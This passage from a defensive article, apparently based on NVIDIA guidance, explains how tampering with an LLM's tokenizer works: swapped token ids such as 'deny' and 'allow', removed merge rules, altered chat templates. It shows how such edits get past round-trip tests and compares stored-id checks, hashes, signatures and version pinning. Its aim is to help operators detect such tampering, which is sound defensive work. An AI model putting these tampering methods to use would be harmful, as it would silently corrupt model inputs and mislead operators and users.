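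A round-trip test encodes some text, decodes the ids and compares the result with the original. It would also expose that edit if the text included both words, since id 3499 can decode to only one of them. But NVIDIA warns that a more careful change can make the decoded text match the original. For example, if somebody swaps the ids of ab and abab in the toy vocabulary, the tokenizer encodes "abab" as 2 instead of 3 and decodes 2 as "abab". The decoded text matches and every entry still has its own id, but the model processes the input as "ab".

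A stronger test checks that later versions of the tokenizer produce the same ids as a version known to be good. The operator encodes a fixed set of texts with the good version, stores the ids, and compares them with each later version's output. If the texts include every vocabulary entry as well as ordinary sentences, the test covers most accidental and deliberate changes.

| Change | Search for duplicate ids | Round-trip test | Comparison with stored ids | File hash |
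|---|---|---|---|---|
| "deny" gets the id of "allow" | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Two words swap ids | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| A merge rule disappears | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| The chat template changes | Missed | Missed | Found only if the test uses the template | Found if the hash covers the template |

The table applies only if the test texts contain the affected words. Round-trip tests can also fail on an unaltered tokenizer. The BERT tokenizer in NVIDIA's example lowercases its input, so "Deny" is decoded as "deny". An operator can avoid this failure by comparing the decoded text with the normalized text, but the test then can't detect changes to the normalizer.

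### Hashes, signatures and versions

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from all the bytes of a file. Changing any byte gives a different hash, so the operator can record the hash of an approved file and refuse to start the server if the current file's hash differs. This is called pinning. The operator has to store the recorded hash where someone who can edit the tokenizer can't change it, or an attacker could replace both.

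NVIDIA stresses that the check has to happen at runtime. A file may be correct in storage but change during the server's build or startup, or the server may load a different copy from its cache. It is therefore safest for the program that loads the tokenizer to compute the hash from the bytes it is about to load.

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the operator approved it. If the publisher's original was malicious, the hash will still match. A digital signature adds evidence about the source, because only the holder of a private key can produce it and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. NVIDIA points to a working group on model signing at the Open Source Security Foundation. A signature still doesn't show that the signer's files are harmless, and an attacker who takes over the publisher's signing process could sign an altered file.

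One signature should cover the weights, tokenizer files and chat template. If each is signed separately, an attacker could pair one model's tokenizer with another model's weights. Every signature would still be valid, but the token ids would select the wrong embeddings.

Version control helps with intended changes by recording who changed a file and showing the old and new lines side by side. The tokenizer file is plain text, which makes it easy to tamper with, but also makes tampering easy to spot if somebody reads the changed lines. A reviewer can see, for example, that "deny" has a new id. A new vocabulary with thousands of changed lines is harder to review this way, so checking it against stored ids is more useful.

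The tokenizer's code also needs a fixed version. The changes to Qwen's tokenizer showed that an ordinary update can turn off the protection against typed control markers, and an operator who installs updates automatically would lose it. A hash of the vocabulary alone would not reveal the change. The shop should pin the code and all the files together, and repeat its tests before approving a new combination.

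Logs of token ids help an investigator find out when an altered file came into use, especially if the logs also record the file's hash. A log of text may look normal because the altered tokenizer produced that text.

Customers of an API that accepts only strings can't check the provider's files. They can test the model's behaviour, but asking it to repeat important words is not enough. If "deny" and "allow" have swapped ids, a model asked to repeat "deny" receives the id that stood for "allow" in training. It returns the same id, which the tokenizer turns back into "deny". A question about meaning would reveal the swap, because a model asked whether guards who deny entry open the door or keep it shut would probably give the wrong answer.
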